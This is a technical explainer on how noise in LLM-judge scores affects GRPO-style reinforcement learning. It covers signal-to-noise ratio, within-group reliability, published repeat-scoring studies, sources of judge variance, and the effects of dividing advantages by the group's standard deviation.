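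Suppose a judge scores the four rollouts from the first example a second time, with these results:

| Rollout | First score | Second score | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 8 | 7 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 9 | 7 | 8 | 2 |
| D | 5 | 7 | 6 | 2 |

The judge noise is the average of the last column, 1.5. The four means have a variance of 6.92. With two scorings, the first term is half the judge noise, 0.75, so the single-call variance is 7.67. The squared SNR is 7.67/1.5 − 1, or 4.11, and the SNR is about 2. Even at this level the winner changed, from C on the first scoring to A on the second. (One group is far too few for a real estimate.)

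#### Why the scores should not be averaged first

Averaging the J scores of each rollout divides the noise variance by J, so the squared SNR of the averages is J times that of a single score. A judge with an SNR of 1 would appear to have an SNR of 2.24 after five scorings. That figure is right if training also calls the judge five times per rollout and averages the results. Chen and colleagues call it once, so using the averages would have greatly overstated the SNR of the scores they train on.

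#### Use as a screen

Chen and colleagues distinguish an SNR test from calibration, meaning whether differences in a judge's scores match the differences in quality that experts see. Calibration determines whether a reward is valid, but experts can't review the judge again after every change to its prompt, rubric, model or settings. Re-scoring is easy enough to repeat each time, so they used SNR as a first filter and rejected configurations in which noise dominated the apparent differences between rollouts. When changes to the prompt and rubric didn't raise SNR enough, they switched to a stronger judge model.

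They report that SNR predicted whether a reward would improve during training, but they call it an imperfect diagnostic. They did not try to maximise it, which seems wise, since a judge that only counted words would have no noise, and so an unbeatable SNR, without measuring quality.

The estimator can hide a problem for algorithms that divide by the group's standard deviation, as Thomson's training does. It averages the variances over prompts before taking the ratio, so prompts with large differences between rollouts dominate. Suppose the noise variance is 0.01 on every prompt, and the signal variance is 0.04 on half the prompts and zero on the rest. The average signal variance is 0.02, which gives an adequate-looking SNR of 1.41. But in half the groups the scores differ only by noise, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies that noise into advantages as large as those in the other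 groups. An estimate from a single group is too noisy to reveal this, but a developer can compute SNR separately for each task type or difficulty level.

Ties need to be reported separately too, because a judge that gave every rollout full marks would have perfect agreement between repeated scorings, but its SNR would be undefined (zero divided by zero). *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), a study of judges for open-ended training tasks, measures both the share of rollout pairs in a group with identical rewards and the share of groups in which all the rewards are identical. In a group with six rewards of 0.8, one of 0.6 and one of 0, for example, 15 of the 28 pairs tie, but the group still produces a training signal.

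### Reliability and the intraclass correlation

SNR has no upper limit, which makes it awkward to compare with correlations. Within-group reliability expresses the same information on a scale from 0 to 1, as the share of single-call variance that is signal:

$$R = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{signal}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{signal}}+\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}} = \frac{\text{SNR}^2}{1+\text{SNR}^2}$$

An SNR of 0.5 corresponds to a reliability of 0.20, an SNR of 1 to 0.50, 2 to 0.80 and 3 to 0.90.

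Reliability is also the expected correlation between two scorings of the same groups. Each score is the rollout's expected score plus noise that is independent between scorings. Within a group, the covariance of the two scorings is therefore the signal variance, and the variance of each scoring is the signal variance plus the noise variance. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives R. A developer with two scores per rollout can therefore estimate R without the variance formulas, by subtracting the group means from each set of scores and correlating the two sets.

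This kind of ratio is an intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variance that comes from real differences between the things being measured. Of its several versions, ICC(2,1) counts a general shift between runs as error, such as lower scores for everything in the second run, while ICC(3,1) ignores such shifts. Repeated calls to an unchanged judge are unlikely to produce this kind of shift, so the choice of version rarely matters here. The choice of outputs to compare matters far more. Within-group reliability is an ICC among rollouts of one prompt, but most published ICCs for judges compare outputs for different prompts.

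### How pooling inflates self-consistency

Take a judge that scores from 0 to 1. Suppose the variance of its scores between prompts is 0.18, the variance between rollouts of the same prompt is 0.01, and the judge noise is 0.01. If a developer scores everything twice and correlates all the scores together, the differences between prompts count as stable variance:

$$\frac{0.18+0.01}{0.18+0.01+0.01} = 0.95 \qquad\qquad \frac{0.01}{0.01+0.01} = 0.50$$

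The within-group correlation on the right means that half the variance in the centred scores is noise, even though the pooled correlation on the left is nearly perfect. If the scores are normally distributed, two scorings would put a pair of rollouts in the same order only two-thirds of the time, compared with half the time by chance.

The pooled figure barely depends on whether the judge can distinguish rollouts at all:

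| | Prompt variance | Rollout variance | Judge noise | Pooled correlation | Within-group correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge above | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Same noise, no stable differences between rollouts | 0.18 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0 |
| A tenth of the noise | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Same judge, prompts that all score alike | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

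The pooled correlations of the first two judges differ by only 0.003 before rounding, yet the second judge is useless for training. The judge in the last row is exactly as noisy as the one in the first, and its pooled correlation drops to 0.50 only because the prompts no longer differ. A high pooled self-consistency may therefore come mainly from a varied set of prompts.

### Published repeat scorings

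Four studies from 2026 show how much the reported figures depend on study design. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, Kim (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite convert pictures of tables into HTML and revise its work seven times. The same model also judged each version from 0 to 100.

*Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to check each patch, or proposed code fix, against a list of typically about ten yes-or-no criteria. A patch's score is the weighted share of the criteria it satisfies. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a similar checklist for solutions to maths problems, with the smaller GPT-OSS-20B as judge. In *ReFigBench* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2026), ten combinations of model and software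 redrew scientific figures as PowerPoint slides, and GPT-5.4 marked each slide out of 100.

| Study | Stored outputs | Scorings of each | Agreement over all outputs | Agreement on order within a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim | 39 tables, 8 versions each | 3 | 68.6% of versions got the same score every time | Kendall's W of 0.362 |
| Gerek and colleagues | 100 tasks, 4 patches each | 5 | Pearson correlation of 0.985 | Kendall's tau-b of 0.960 |
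| Xie and colleagues | 10 solutions | 10 | 98.3% agreement on verdicts | – |
| Fan and colleagues | 1,000 figures, 10 slides each | 3 | ICC of 0.78 to 0.89 for each system | – |

The figures in this table measure different things, and the outputs being judged vary much more for some figures than for others. The table therefore doesn't show that judges are consistent on code and maths but not on tables.

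#### Identical scores, different rankings

Kendall's W measures how well several rankings agree. Add up the ranks that each output receives over m scorings. If the rankings are identical, these totals are as far apart as they can be and W is 1. If the rankings cancel out so that every output has the same total, W is 0. For n outputs,

$$W = \frac{12\,S}{m^2\,(n^3-n)}$$

where S is the sum of the squared differences between the rank totals and their mean. Unrelated rankings don't give zero, because a few random rankings partly agree by luck. Their average W is 1/m, which is 0.333 for three scorings. Kim's mean of 0.362 is therefore barely above chance, and the median is 0.333. Converted into an average Spearman correlation between pairs of scorings, using (mW − 1)/(m − 1), the mean is about 0.04.

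This can happen even when most scores stay the same, because the few that change decide the ranking when the rest are tied. Suppose a judge scores eight versions of a table three times, each time giving 90 to a different version and 95 to the rest. Five of the eight versions (62.5%) get the same score all three times, but the average correlation between the three rankings is −0.14 because each puts a different version last.

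The effect on selection was large. Only 41% of tables had the same set of top-scoring versions on all three scorings. Kim also computed what share of the possible improvement over the first version the judge's picks achieved. The share was −42% with the original scores, and −31%, −6% and −7% when the same stored versions were scored again. A negative share means that the picks were worse than the first version. An experimenter who scored the outputs only once could have reported any of these figures.

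Still, a W of 0.362 probably understates how well this judge would rank ordinary rollouts. The eight versions were successive revisions, and on the set of financial tables about 54% of revisions changed nothing. Identical copies have no correct order, so any ranking of them is random. A GRPO group of independent samples would usually contain more real differences. Ties also lower W under the formula above, which gives a value below 1 even if every score repeats exactly, unless it is adjusted for them.

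#### How far apart the outputs are

Gerek and colleagues measured agreement on order within a task, which is what training needs, and found it was high. All five scorings ordered the four patches identically for 63 of the 100 tasks. However, the patches were easy to keep in order because they were chosen to be far apart. For each task, the researchers had picked the lowest-, middle- and highest-scoring submissions and added the reference solution.

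Their figure for the noise itself is easier to apply to other settings. The standard deviation of a patch's score over the five runs averaged 0.020. If the expected scores of a group's rollouts have a standard deviation of 0.20, this judge's reliability is 0.99. If a well-trained model's rollouts have expected scores with a standard deviation of only 0.02, the same judge's reliability is 0.50. The noise was 0.012 for patches scoring above 0.8 and 0.034 for those between 0.4 and 0.6, so a developer should repeat the measurement as training raises the model's scores.

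Fan and colleagues provide another case in which the spread of the outputs hides the noise. They also scored every slide three times with a second judge, Qwen3.6-27B. For the weakest systems, its scores for an unchanged slide had a standard deviation of about 7 points, compared with under 4 for GPT-5.4. Yet the two judges had almost the same ICCs, at 0.79 to 0.89 and 0.78 to 0.89, because the noisier judge also spread its scores more widely.

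#### Agreement rates

The 98.3% in Xie and colleagues' study is the rate at which repeated yes-or-no verdicts on the same solution agreed. It isn't a correlation, and how good it is depends on how often the answer is yes. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement p₀ with the agreement pₑ that unrelated verdicts would reach by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_0 - p_e}{1-p_e}$$

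If half the verdicts are yes, unrelated verdicts agree half the time, and 98.3% agreement gives a kappa of 0.97. But some items rarely apply. Among correct solutions, the judge found only 2.5% of the listed pitfalls. Unrelated verdicts at that rate would agree 95% of the time, so 98.3% agreement would give a kappa of 0.65. When two scorings have the same share of yes verdicts, kappa equals the correlation between them, so it is better than raw agreement for comparison with a reliability.

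Xie and colleagues checked the judge on ten solutions to see whether an unstable judge could explain the difference between two training methods that shared it. A check that small is reasonable for that purpose, but it doesn't show how well the judge ranks several solutions to the same problem.

*Rating Roulette* corrects for chance with Krippendorff's alpha, which works like kappa but handles more than two runs. On the chat benchmark MT-Bench, alpha over three runs was 0.265 for Llama 3.1 and 0.507 for DeepSeek-R1. Alpha also varied with the quality being rated. On news summaries, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 rated coherence consistently across runs, but not fluency. One likely reason is that nearly all modern summaries are fluent, so there were few real differences for the ratings to reflect.

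#### Stable averages

In Fan and colleagues' study, no system's average moved by more than 0.4 points across the three GPT-5.4 runs. The scores of single slides varied much more, with an average standard deviation of 3.0 to 3.8 points depending on the system. The same amount of noise explains both results, because averaging over 1,000 figures divides a standard deviation of 3.3 by about 32, which leaves 0.1.

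Fan and colleagues treat a margin under two points as a tie. With this much noise, the scores of two equally good slides would differ by more than two points about two-thirds of the time. This hardly matters for a leaderboard, but GRPO would turn each of those differences into an advantage. Judging how serious the problem is would require comparing the ten slides for the same figure, whereas each of their ICCs compares a single system's slides for different figures.

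### Where the variation comes from

The most obvious source of judge noise is random token sampling, which the developer controls through the temperature. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) had a judge score 30 answers five times at each of three temperatures. The standard deviation of an answer's five scores, averaged over the answers, rose from 0.07 to 0.59 to 1.01 across the three temperatures. The Spearman correlation between the judge's mean score and the intended level of sycophancy stayed at about 0.88 at all three. But the answers deliberately covered a wide range of levels, and the correlation used means of five scores, so the noise would affect rankings of similar rollouts based on single scores much more.

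A judge's output often varies between runs even at temperature 0, where it always picks the most probable token and should in principle be consistent. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), 94% of Claude Haiku 4.5's scores at temperature 0 were identical over three runs, with an ICC of 0.977. But nearly a third of the scores from Kim's judge changed at the same setting. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, roughly half the variance between repeats remained at temperature 0 for the mid-priced and expensive judges.

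Part of the explanation is rounding. Computers store each number with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A server processes many users' requests together, and the order of its additions can change with the number of requests in the batch. The effect on any token's probability is tiny, but if two tokens are almost equally likely, it can change which one the judge outputs. The rest of the judge's text then differs too, and may end in a different score.

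A judge that reasons at length before scoring passes through more of these near-ties and has more chances to diverge through ordinary sampling. When Gerek and colleagues raised GPT-5.4's reasoning effort from none to medium, the standard deviation for one patch rose from 0.020 to 0.030, tau-b fell from 0.960 to 0.923, and the judge produced about ten times as many output tokens. Their test couldn't determine whether the extra reasoning made the scores more accurate.

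The provider can also add variation by sending requests to different hardware or software. An intermediary sent Kim's requests to two of Google's services, which both reported the same model version. Kim suspects that switching between them contributed to the variation but could not confirm it. A developer should therefore run the repeat scorings through the same service as the training run and spread them over time.

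Judge noise also depends on what the judge is asked to do. Chen and colleagues split quality into separate criteria partly because a judge giving a single overall score has to weigh several qualities at once, and it weighs them differently from one call to the next.

#### What to repeat and what to hold fixed

Many rewards involve more than one model call. For Thomson's factuality reward, a first call extracts the claims in a report and later calls check them against sources. If a developer stores the extracted claims and repeats only the checking, the estimate will leave out the noise from extraction. The repeat should include every step that training runs separately for each rollout, and hold fixed whatever the rollouts in a group share.

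Rubrics usually belong to the second kind, because all the rollouts of a prompt face the same one. Gerek and colleagues had a model write three independent rubrics per task. Tau-b between the resulting orders was only 0.73 to 0.75, and the standard deviation of scores across rubrics was about four times that across repeated judgings under one rubric. If a developer generates one rubric per prompt and keeps it, repeating the judge calls can't reveal this variation, even though the order of the rollouts still depends on which rubric the model happened to write.

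### Testing scorers that always return the same score

Learned reward models and other scorers that involve no sampling have zero judge noise, apart from rounding, and a reliability of 1, provided they don't give every rollout in a group the same score. The same would be true of a reward model with random weights, so re-scoring is informative only for judges that sample.

For such a scorer, the developer can replace repeated calls with changes that ought not to affect the ranking, and check whether they do. One option is to change the training seed, the number that fixes the random starting weights and the order of the training examples. The developer trains the reward model several times with different seeds and has each copy score the same stored rollouts. Rankings that change with the seed come from chance in a single training run, not from the training data. Before comparing the copies,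 the developer should subtract each group's mean and divide by its standard deviation, because a reward model's average score for a prompt can be arbitrary.

Paraphrasing takes less compute than training several copies. A language model can reword each answer or change its layout without changing its content, and the developer scores all the versions. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) defines judge error in GRPO as the change in score when the same response is presented differently. The test is relevant to training even though rollouts aren't paraphrased there, because each rollout in a group has its own wording and layout. A scorer that is sensitive to them adds score differences within the group that are unrelated to content.

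For images, the equivalent is an irrelevant change such as saving the file again at slightly lower quality, resizing it by a few per cent or trimming a few pixels from the border. Mirroring is riskier because it reverses any lettering and would make an image violate an instruction such as "the dog on the left".

The formulas stay the same, with J versions of a rollout in place of J calls, but the noise figure depends on how much the rollouts are changed. The developer can use it to compare two reward models tested on the same altered rollouts, but not to compare a reward model with the call-to-call noise of a prompted judge. The developer also has to check that the changes are irrelevant to quality, because a paraphrase that drops a caveat from a legal memo should get a lower score.

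## How judge noise changes the advantages

A judge usually scores each rollout only once during training, so any noise in that score carries over into the advantages. The harm depends on how far apart the rollouts' expected scores are and whether the algorithm divides by the group's standard deviation. As with re-scoring, a rollout's expected score counts as correct here, even where the judge is consistently wrong.

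### Noise after subtracting the mean

Write the score of rollout i as its expected score plus an error:

$$r_i = t_i + e_i$$

The errors average zero, have variance σₑ² (the judge noise) and are independent of each other. Subtracting the group's mean score leaves the true difference, tᵢ minus the mean of t, plus a centred error:

$$e_i - \bar e = \left(1-\tfrac1G\right)e_i - \tfrac1G\sum_{k\neq i} e_k$$

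The variance of this centred error is

$$\left(1-\tfrac1G\right)^2\sigma_e^2 + \frac{G-1}{G^2}\,\sigma_e^2 = \sigma_e^2\left(1-\tfrac1G\right)$$

Subtracting the mean therefore removes only one part in G of the noise variance, or an eighth in a group of eight.

Now take a rollout whose expected score is one standard deviation above its group's mean, where the standard deviation is the square root of the within-group signal. It should get a positive advantage, and it does unless its centred error is more than one such standard deviation below zero. If the errors are normally distributed, the probability of the right sign is

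$$P(\text{right sign}) = \Phi\left(\frac{\text{SNR}}{\sqrt{1-1/G}}\right)$$

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than x. For a judge with equal signal and noise (an SNR of 1) and groups of eight, this is Φ(1.07), or about 0.86. Training would push this clearly better rollout in the wrong direction about one time in seven.

*Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* derives the same formula with √SNR in place of SNR, because it defines SNR as a ratio of variances. The paper calls the result optimistic, since most rollouts are less than one standard deviation from the mean. If the expected scores are also normally distributed, the probability for a randomly chosen rollout is ½ + arcsin(√R)/π, where R is the within-group reliability.

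| SNR | Reliability | Right sign, one standard deviation from the mean (G = 8) | Right sign, random rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.90 | over 0.99 | 0.90 |

The last column makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is, because most sign errors occur in rollouts near the mean, where the correct advantage is small.

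Normal errors are a poor model for a judge that uses a few whole-number scores. *Correct Is Not Enough* shows that, for any error distribution, the probability that noise reverses the order of two rollouts is at most the sum of their error variances divided by the square of the gap between their true scores. If the gap is three times the standard deviation of the noise in each score, the bound is 22%, while normal noise would reverse the pair only 1.7% of the time.

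The formula also depends on whether sensitivity to wording and layout counts as an error. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* treats it as one. In that paper's tests on travel plans, Gemini 3 Flash at temperature 0 gave an unchanged plan the same score every time, but its scores for rewordings of good plans for eight people had a variance of 1.46 on a scale from 1 to 10.

#### Errors that the whole group shares

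If a judge misreads a prompt and takes a point off every answer to it, the error cancels, like the lenient judge's extra point in the first worked example. More generally, if the errors of any two rollouts in a group have correlation ρ, the variance of the centred error is

$$\sigma_e^2\,(1-\rho)\left(1-\tfrac1G\right)$$

so a positive correlation makes the advantages more accurate for a given amount of judge noise. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* lists correlated noise among the reasons why real judges do worse than the formula predicts, but errors that all the rollouts share equally have the opposite effect. The concern is better founded for errors that only some of the rollouts share. If a judge marks down every answer that contains a table, the error doesn't cancel, and it pushes all those rollouts in the same direction.

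### Dividing by a noisy standard deviation

Judge noise also increases the spread of scores within a group. In a large group, the variance of the observed scores is close to the signal variance σₜ² plus the noise variance σₑ². Dividing by the square root of this sum gives an expected advantage of

$$\mathrm{E}[A_i] \approx \frac{t_i-\bar t}{\sqrt{\sigma_t^2+\sigma_e^2}} = \frac{t_i-\bar t}{\sigma_t}\,\sqrt{R}$$

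The fraction on the right is the advantage that a noiseless judge would give. Noise therefore multiplies the expected advantage by the square root of the within-group reliability. At an SNR of 1, a rollout whose noiseless advantage is +1 gets about +0.71 on average.

This result assumes that the noise has the same variance for every rollout and is independent of the expected scores. It also assumes that the group is large enough for the standard deviation to be close to its long-run value. *SocialRL* (2026), a paper on training models for social conversations, shows that the bias from finite groups shrinks in proportion to 1/G. The bias is already small in groups of eight, where the average correlation between the noisy and noiseless advantages is 0.68 instead of 0.71 at an SNR of 1 with normal scores.

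*ViRA* proves that the squared advantages in a group always average exactly 1 unless all the scores are equal. Noise therefore replaces part of the signal instead of simply adding to it, and the signal's share of the squared advantage is about R, the judge's reliability. With a reliability of 0.5, updates are the usual size, but half of the squared advantage is noise. The penalty for drifting from the reference model does not shrink with the signal, so it becomes about 1.4 times as strong relative to the useful part of the reward.

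### Right-or-wrong verdicts

Additive noise doesn't describe a judge that only answers right or wrong. Such a judge makes errors by failing correct answers or passing wrong ones, and the two may happen at different rates. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse this case. With δ_FN for the share of correct answers that the judge fails and δ_FP for the share of wrong answers that it passes, they define

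$$J = 1-\delta_{FN}-\delta_{FP}$$

J is the pass rate for correct answers minus the pass rate for wrong ones. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness.

Suppose a share p of the model's answers to a prompt are wrong. The overall pass rate is then q = (1 − δ_FN) − Jp, and the standard deviation of the verdicts is σ(p) = √(q(1 − q)). On average, the verdicts for correct and wrong answers differ by J. Subtracting the mean leaves this difference alone and dividing by the standard deviation rescales it, so in large groups

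$$\mathrm{E}[A \mid \text{correct}] - \mathrm{E}[A \mid \text{wrong}] = \frac{J}{\sigma(p)}$$

Take a judge that passes 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, so that J is 0.6:

| Share of answers that are correct | Judge's pass rate | Gap with a perfect judge | Gap with this judge | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.33 | 4.59 | 1.28 | 0.28 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 2.00 | 1.22 | 0.61 |
| 95% | 0.87 | 4.59 | 1.78 | 0.39 |

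The ratio in the last column is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, which plays the same role as √R above. The same judge is therefore much less useful on prompts that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

The reason is clearest on an easy prompt, where each answer is correct with probability 0.95. All eight answers in a group are then correct 66% of the time, and those groups should contribute nothing to training. But this judge will mark at least one of eight correct answers wrong 57% of the time. So in 38% of all groups, it causes a full-size update that penalizes only correct answers.

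#### When J is zero or negative

Rad and colleagues use the gap to describe how the share of wrong answers to a prompt changes over training:

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Here η is the learning rate. If J is positive, p falls towards zero however small J is, so noise slows learning but does not change the final result. If J is negative, p rises until all the answers are wrong, as would happen with a judge that passes 40% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones.

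If J is zero, the equation predicts no change on average, but the effect on a real run depends on the judge. A judge that passes everything has a J of zero and produces no updates, because all the scores tie. A judge that scores by coin toss also has a J of zero, but it gives nearly every group full-size advantages in random directions, so the model drifts.

The two kinds of error also have different effects late in training. With a perfect judge, the share of wrong answers eventually falls as 1/t², where t is training time, so training ten times as long cuts it by a factor of 100. This is still true if the judge passes some wrong answers but never fails a correct one. If it fails some correct answers, the share falls only as 1/t, and the same extra training cuts it by a factor of 10. When almost every answer is correct, the correct answers that the judge fails account for most of the spread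 in verdicts. They keep the standard deviation high, which makes the advantages of the few wrong answers small.

To test the boundary at J = 0, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B with GRPO to write Python programs and corrupted the verdicts at chosen rates. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. The added errors were random, whereas a real judge tends to repeat its mistakes on answers of the same kind. J can also vary between prompts, so a judge with a J of 0.6 overall may still have a negative J on questions where the wrong answer sounds more confident. Training on those questions would make the model more likely to answer them incorrectly.

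### Groups with almost equal scores

An error of eᵢ in a score changes the centred score by nearly eᵢ and the advantage by nearly eᵢ/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the group's scores. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) proves this for small errors. An error of 0.02 changes an advantage by about 0.1 when σ is 0.2, and by about 0.5 when σ is 0.04. *RAGEN-2* (2026), a study of why agents' reasoning degrades in training, shows that the squared error of the whole update for a prompt has a lower bound proportional to 1/σ².

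The amplification has a limit, because the noise itself contributes to σ. In the extreme case, all the rollouts in a group have the same expected score, and the advantage becomes

$$A_i = \frac{e_i-\bar e}{\text{standard deviation of the errors}}$$

When the answers are equally good, their advantages consist entirely of noise, but the squared advantages still average 1, however small the judge's errors are. Suppose four such answers get scores of 8.00, 8.00, 8.01 and 7.99. Their advantages are 0, 0, +1.41 and −1.41, so the last two get almost the same advantages as the scores of 9 and 2 in the first worked example. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with only two rollouts, any difference in score gives advantages of +1 and −1, because dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign.

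*MDP-GRPO* (Salmani-Zarchi, Rahimi et al., 2026) calls this low-variance amplification, and *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li et al., 2025) argues that it makes image generators drift towards oversaturated or unnaturally dark pictures as their scores rise. The small constant that implementations add to the denominator gives little protection. With a constant of 0.0001, a group whose scores differ only by noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 still gets advantages 99% as large as it would without the constant. The constant suppresses only differences of about its own size or smaller, such as the rounding errors of a learned reward model.

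*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) provides experimental evidence from agents that rarely complete their tasks. If every rollout in a group fails, the main reward is the same for all of them, and the only variation comes from a tiny extra reward meant to guide learning. Dividing by the standard deviation scales that variation up to the size of a normal advantage. In the paper's experiments, this division alone determined whether the extra reward made training collapse, and the same reward was harmless when only the mean was subtracted. The extra reward wasn't judge noise, but GRPO would scale up judge noise in such a group in the same way.

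#### Exact ties

If all the rollouts in a group are equally good, they should get the same score, so that the group produces no update. But a judge that gives fine-grained scores will almost never score them all exactly the same. DAPO replaces only exactly tied groups, so it can't screen out groups whose scores differ only by noise.

A coarser scale can therefore help when rollouts are equally good. Suppose a judge gives eight such answers whole-number scores, and noise moves each score by a point 5% of the time. About two-thirds of these groups tie and have no effect, whereas a judge with finer scores would produce a noise-only update from every group. In the remaining third, noise distorts the advantage of single rollouts more than it would with finer scores. If seven answers get an 8 and one gets a 7, the 7 has an advantage of −2.65 and the others get +0.38 each. The coarse scale also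 produces ties between answers that differ in quality, and such ties were very common for the judges that Landesberg tested.

#### A judge that adds nothing to another reward

The combined reward in *Correct Is Not Enough* shows how a constant judge score drops out. The model in training writes a plan and a second, fixed model writes code from it. Half the reward depends on whether the code passes its tests. The other half is a score for the plan's quality multiplied by its uplift, which is how much the plan raises the second model's success rate compared with having no plan. Let qᵢ be the success rate with plan i and q₀ the rate without a plan. If the quality score is the same number c for every plan, the expected reward is

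$$\tfrac12(1+c)\,q_i - \tfrac12\,c\,q_0$$

The second term and the factor ½(1 + c) are the same for every plan. GRPO removes the term when it subtracts the mean and the factor when it divides by the standard deviation, which leaves the plans ranked by success rate.

The paper's experiments come close to this case. One run scored the plans with a trained reward model, and another used the prompted judge that gave almost every plan full marks. After training, the system with the reward model solved an average of 54.89% of problems across four coding benchmarks, compared with 51.54% for the system with the prompted judge and 52.28% for one trained on test results alone. Adding the prompted judge therefore didn't help. The reward model had learned from groups that each contained one sound plan and several deliberately damaged versions of it, which is much closer to the comparison GRPO makes than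 scoring plans one by one against a rubric.

#### Fractional rewards in recommender training

Unlike fractional scores, a yes-or-no reward limits how much dividing by the standard deviation can amplify a difference. In a group of eight with at least one pass and one fail, the sample standard deviation is always between 0.354 and 0.535. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* that the scaling therefore differs between any two such groups by at most a factor of 1.51.

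Their example is a model that recommends films, books or music in answer to requests on Reddit. For each request it writes eight lists of 20 titles, and training compares the lists position by position. One natural reward for a title is the share of respondents who named it. Suppose 40 people replied, and at some position one list has a title that one person named, while the other seven lists have titles that nobody named. The rewards are then 0.025 and seven zeros. After subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, the title that one person named gets an advantage of 2.47, the same as if all 40 had named it. When the differences within a group are about as small as the sampling error in these shares, the signs of the advantages depend on who happened to reply. A judge's fine-grained scores for nearly equal rollouts have the same weakness.

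With this fractional reward, a run on Llama-3.2-3B diverged. Its distance from the reference model, measured by the drift penalty, rose from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. With the same reward and extra controls on list length, Qwen3.5-2B trained normally and did as well as it did with a yes-or-no reward. Because the two runs differed in both model and length controls, comparing them doesn't show how much of the divergence came from the division. Li, Jiang and colleagues describe the amplification as a worst case, not a typical outcome.

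### Leaving out the division

Without the division, as in Dr. GRPO, noise no longer shrinks the expected advantage, which equals the true difference between the rollout and its group. Removing the division changes how much each group contributes to the update. The signal-to-noise ratio within a group and the sign of each advantage stay the same, because the division only scales all the advantages in a group by the same positive number.

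Suppose the judge noise has a standard deviation of 0.02 on every prompt. In one group the expected scores have a standard deviation of 0.20, and in another they are all equal. Dividing each advantage by its group's standard deviation makes the squared advantages average 1 in both groups, so half the total comes from the second group, where the scores differ only because of noise. Without the division, the averages are about 0.0404 and 0.0004, and the second group contributes about 1% of the total.

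Dividing every advantage in the batch by one shared number has the same benefit. *ViRA* recommends this because it preserves the ratio between any two advantages. A group's weight is then proportional to the variance of its rewards.

#### What it costs

One drawback is that training now depends on how widely the judge spreads its scores for each kind of prompt. If it scores legal memos from 2 to 9 but short emails only between 6 and 7, the memos will dominate training even if the emails differ just as much in quality. GRPO's division corrects for this, but a batch-wide scale can't, because it applies the same factor to both kinds of prompt.

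Leaving out the division also reduces the weight of very hard and very easy prompts. For right-or-wrong rewards, Bay and Yearick show that the update for a prompt is

$$\sigma\,\Delta s \ \text{ with the division} \qquad\qquad \sigma^2\,\Delta s \ \text{ without it}$$

where Δs is the direction that favours the correct answers over the wrong ones. With eight answers, σ is 0.50 if four are correct and 0.33 if only one is. The harder prompt therefore gets 66% as much weight as the other with the division and 44% without it. On the large set of maths problems they studied, the division raised the share of the total update that goes to very hard and very easy prompts from 13.9% to 24.7%. In a simulated training run on 6,000 prompts, GRPO improved the hardest ones while Dr. GRPO stalled on them.

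This is a good argument for keeping the division when the checker is perfect, since a rare correct answer to a hard problem is valuable. The argument is weaker when the judge is noisy. In the table above, the judge's errors reduced the gap most on prompts with very few or very many correct answers, so the division gives extra weight to the groups whose verdicts are least informative.

Dividing by the standard deviation also changes the size of the update relative to other parts of the training objective. *Plan-R1* (2025), which trains a model to plan safe routes, notes that rewards between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above ½, so the division at least doubles every advantage. If a developer removes it without changing anything else, the penalty for drifting from the reference model can overwhelm the reward. *Plan-R1* uses a fixed constant to restore the balance. It drops the division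 because dividing reduced the weight of unsafe groups, whose rewards varied more than those of safe groups.

*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) argues that the division evens out the sizes of the advantages, which lowers the variance of the update and steadies training. *GDPO* (2026) reports a clear failure without it when training Qwen2.5-1.5B to call software tools, with one reward for the right format and another for the right call. With the division, the trained model used the correct format 76.33% of the time, averaged over five runs. Without it, training improved the reward for correct calls but not the one for format. The model used the correct format 0% of the time, although its calls were almost as accurate as with the division (29.26% compared with 30.18%).

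In their recommender study, Li, Jiang and colleagues compared a batch-wide scale with dividing by each group's own standard deviation. On Qwen3.5-2B, group scaling gave better results with every reward they tried. With the fractional reward, the model's lists included 22.53% of people's suggestions under group scaling and 21.95% under batch scaling. With the yes-or-no reward, the figures were 22.53% and 21.84%. With larger models, the choice made no clear difference for the yes-or-no reward. Batch scaling therefore didn't improve recommendations, even with the fractional reward, where in theory it should have helped most.

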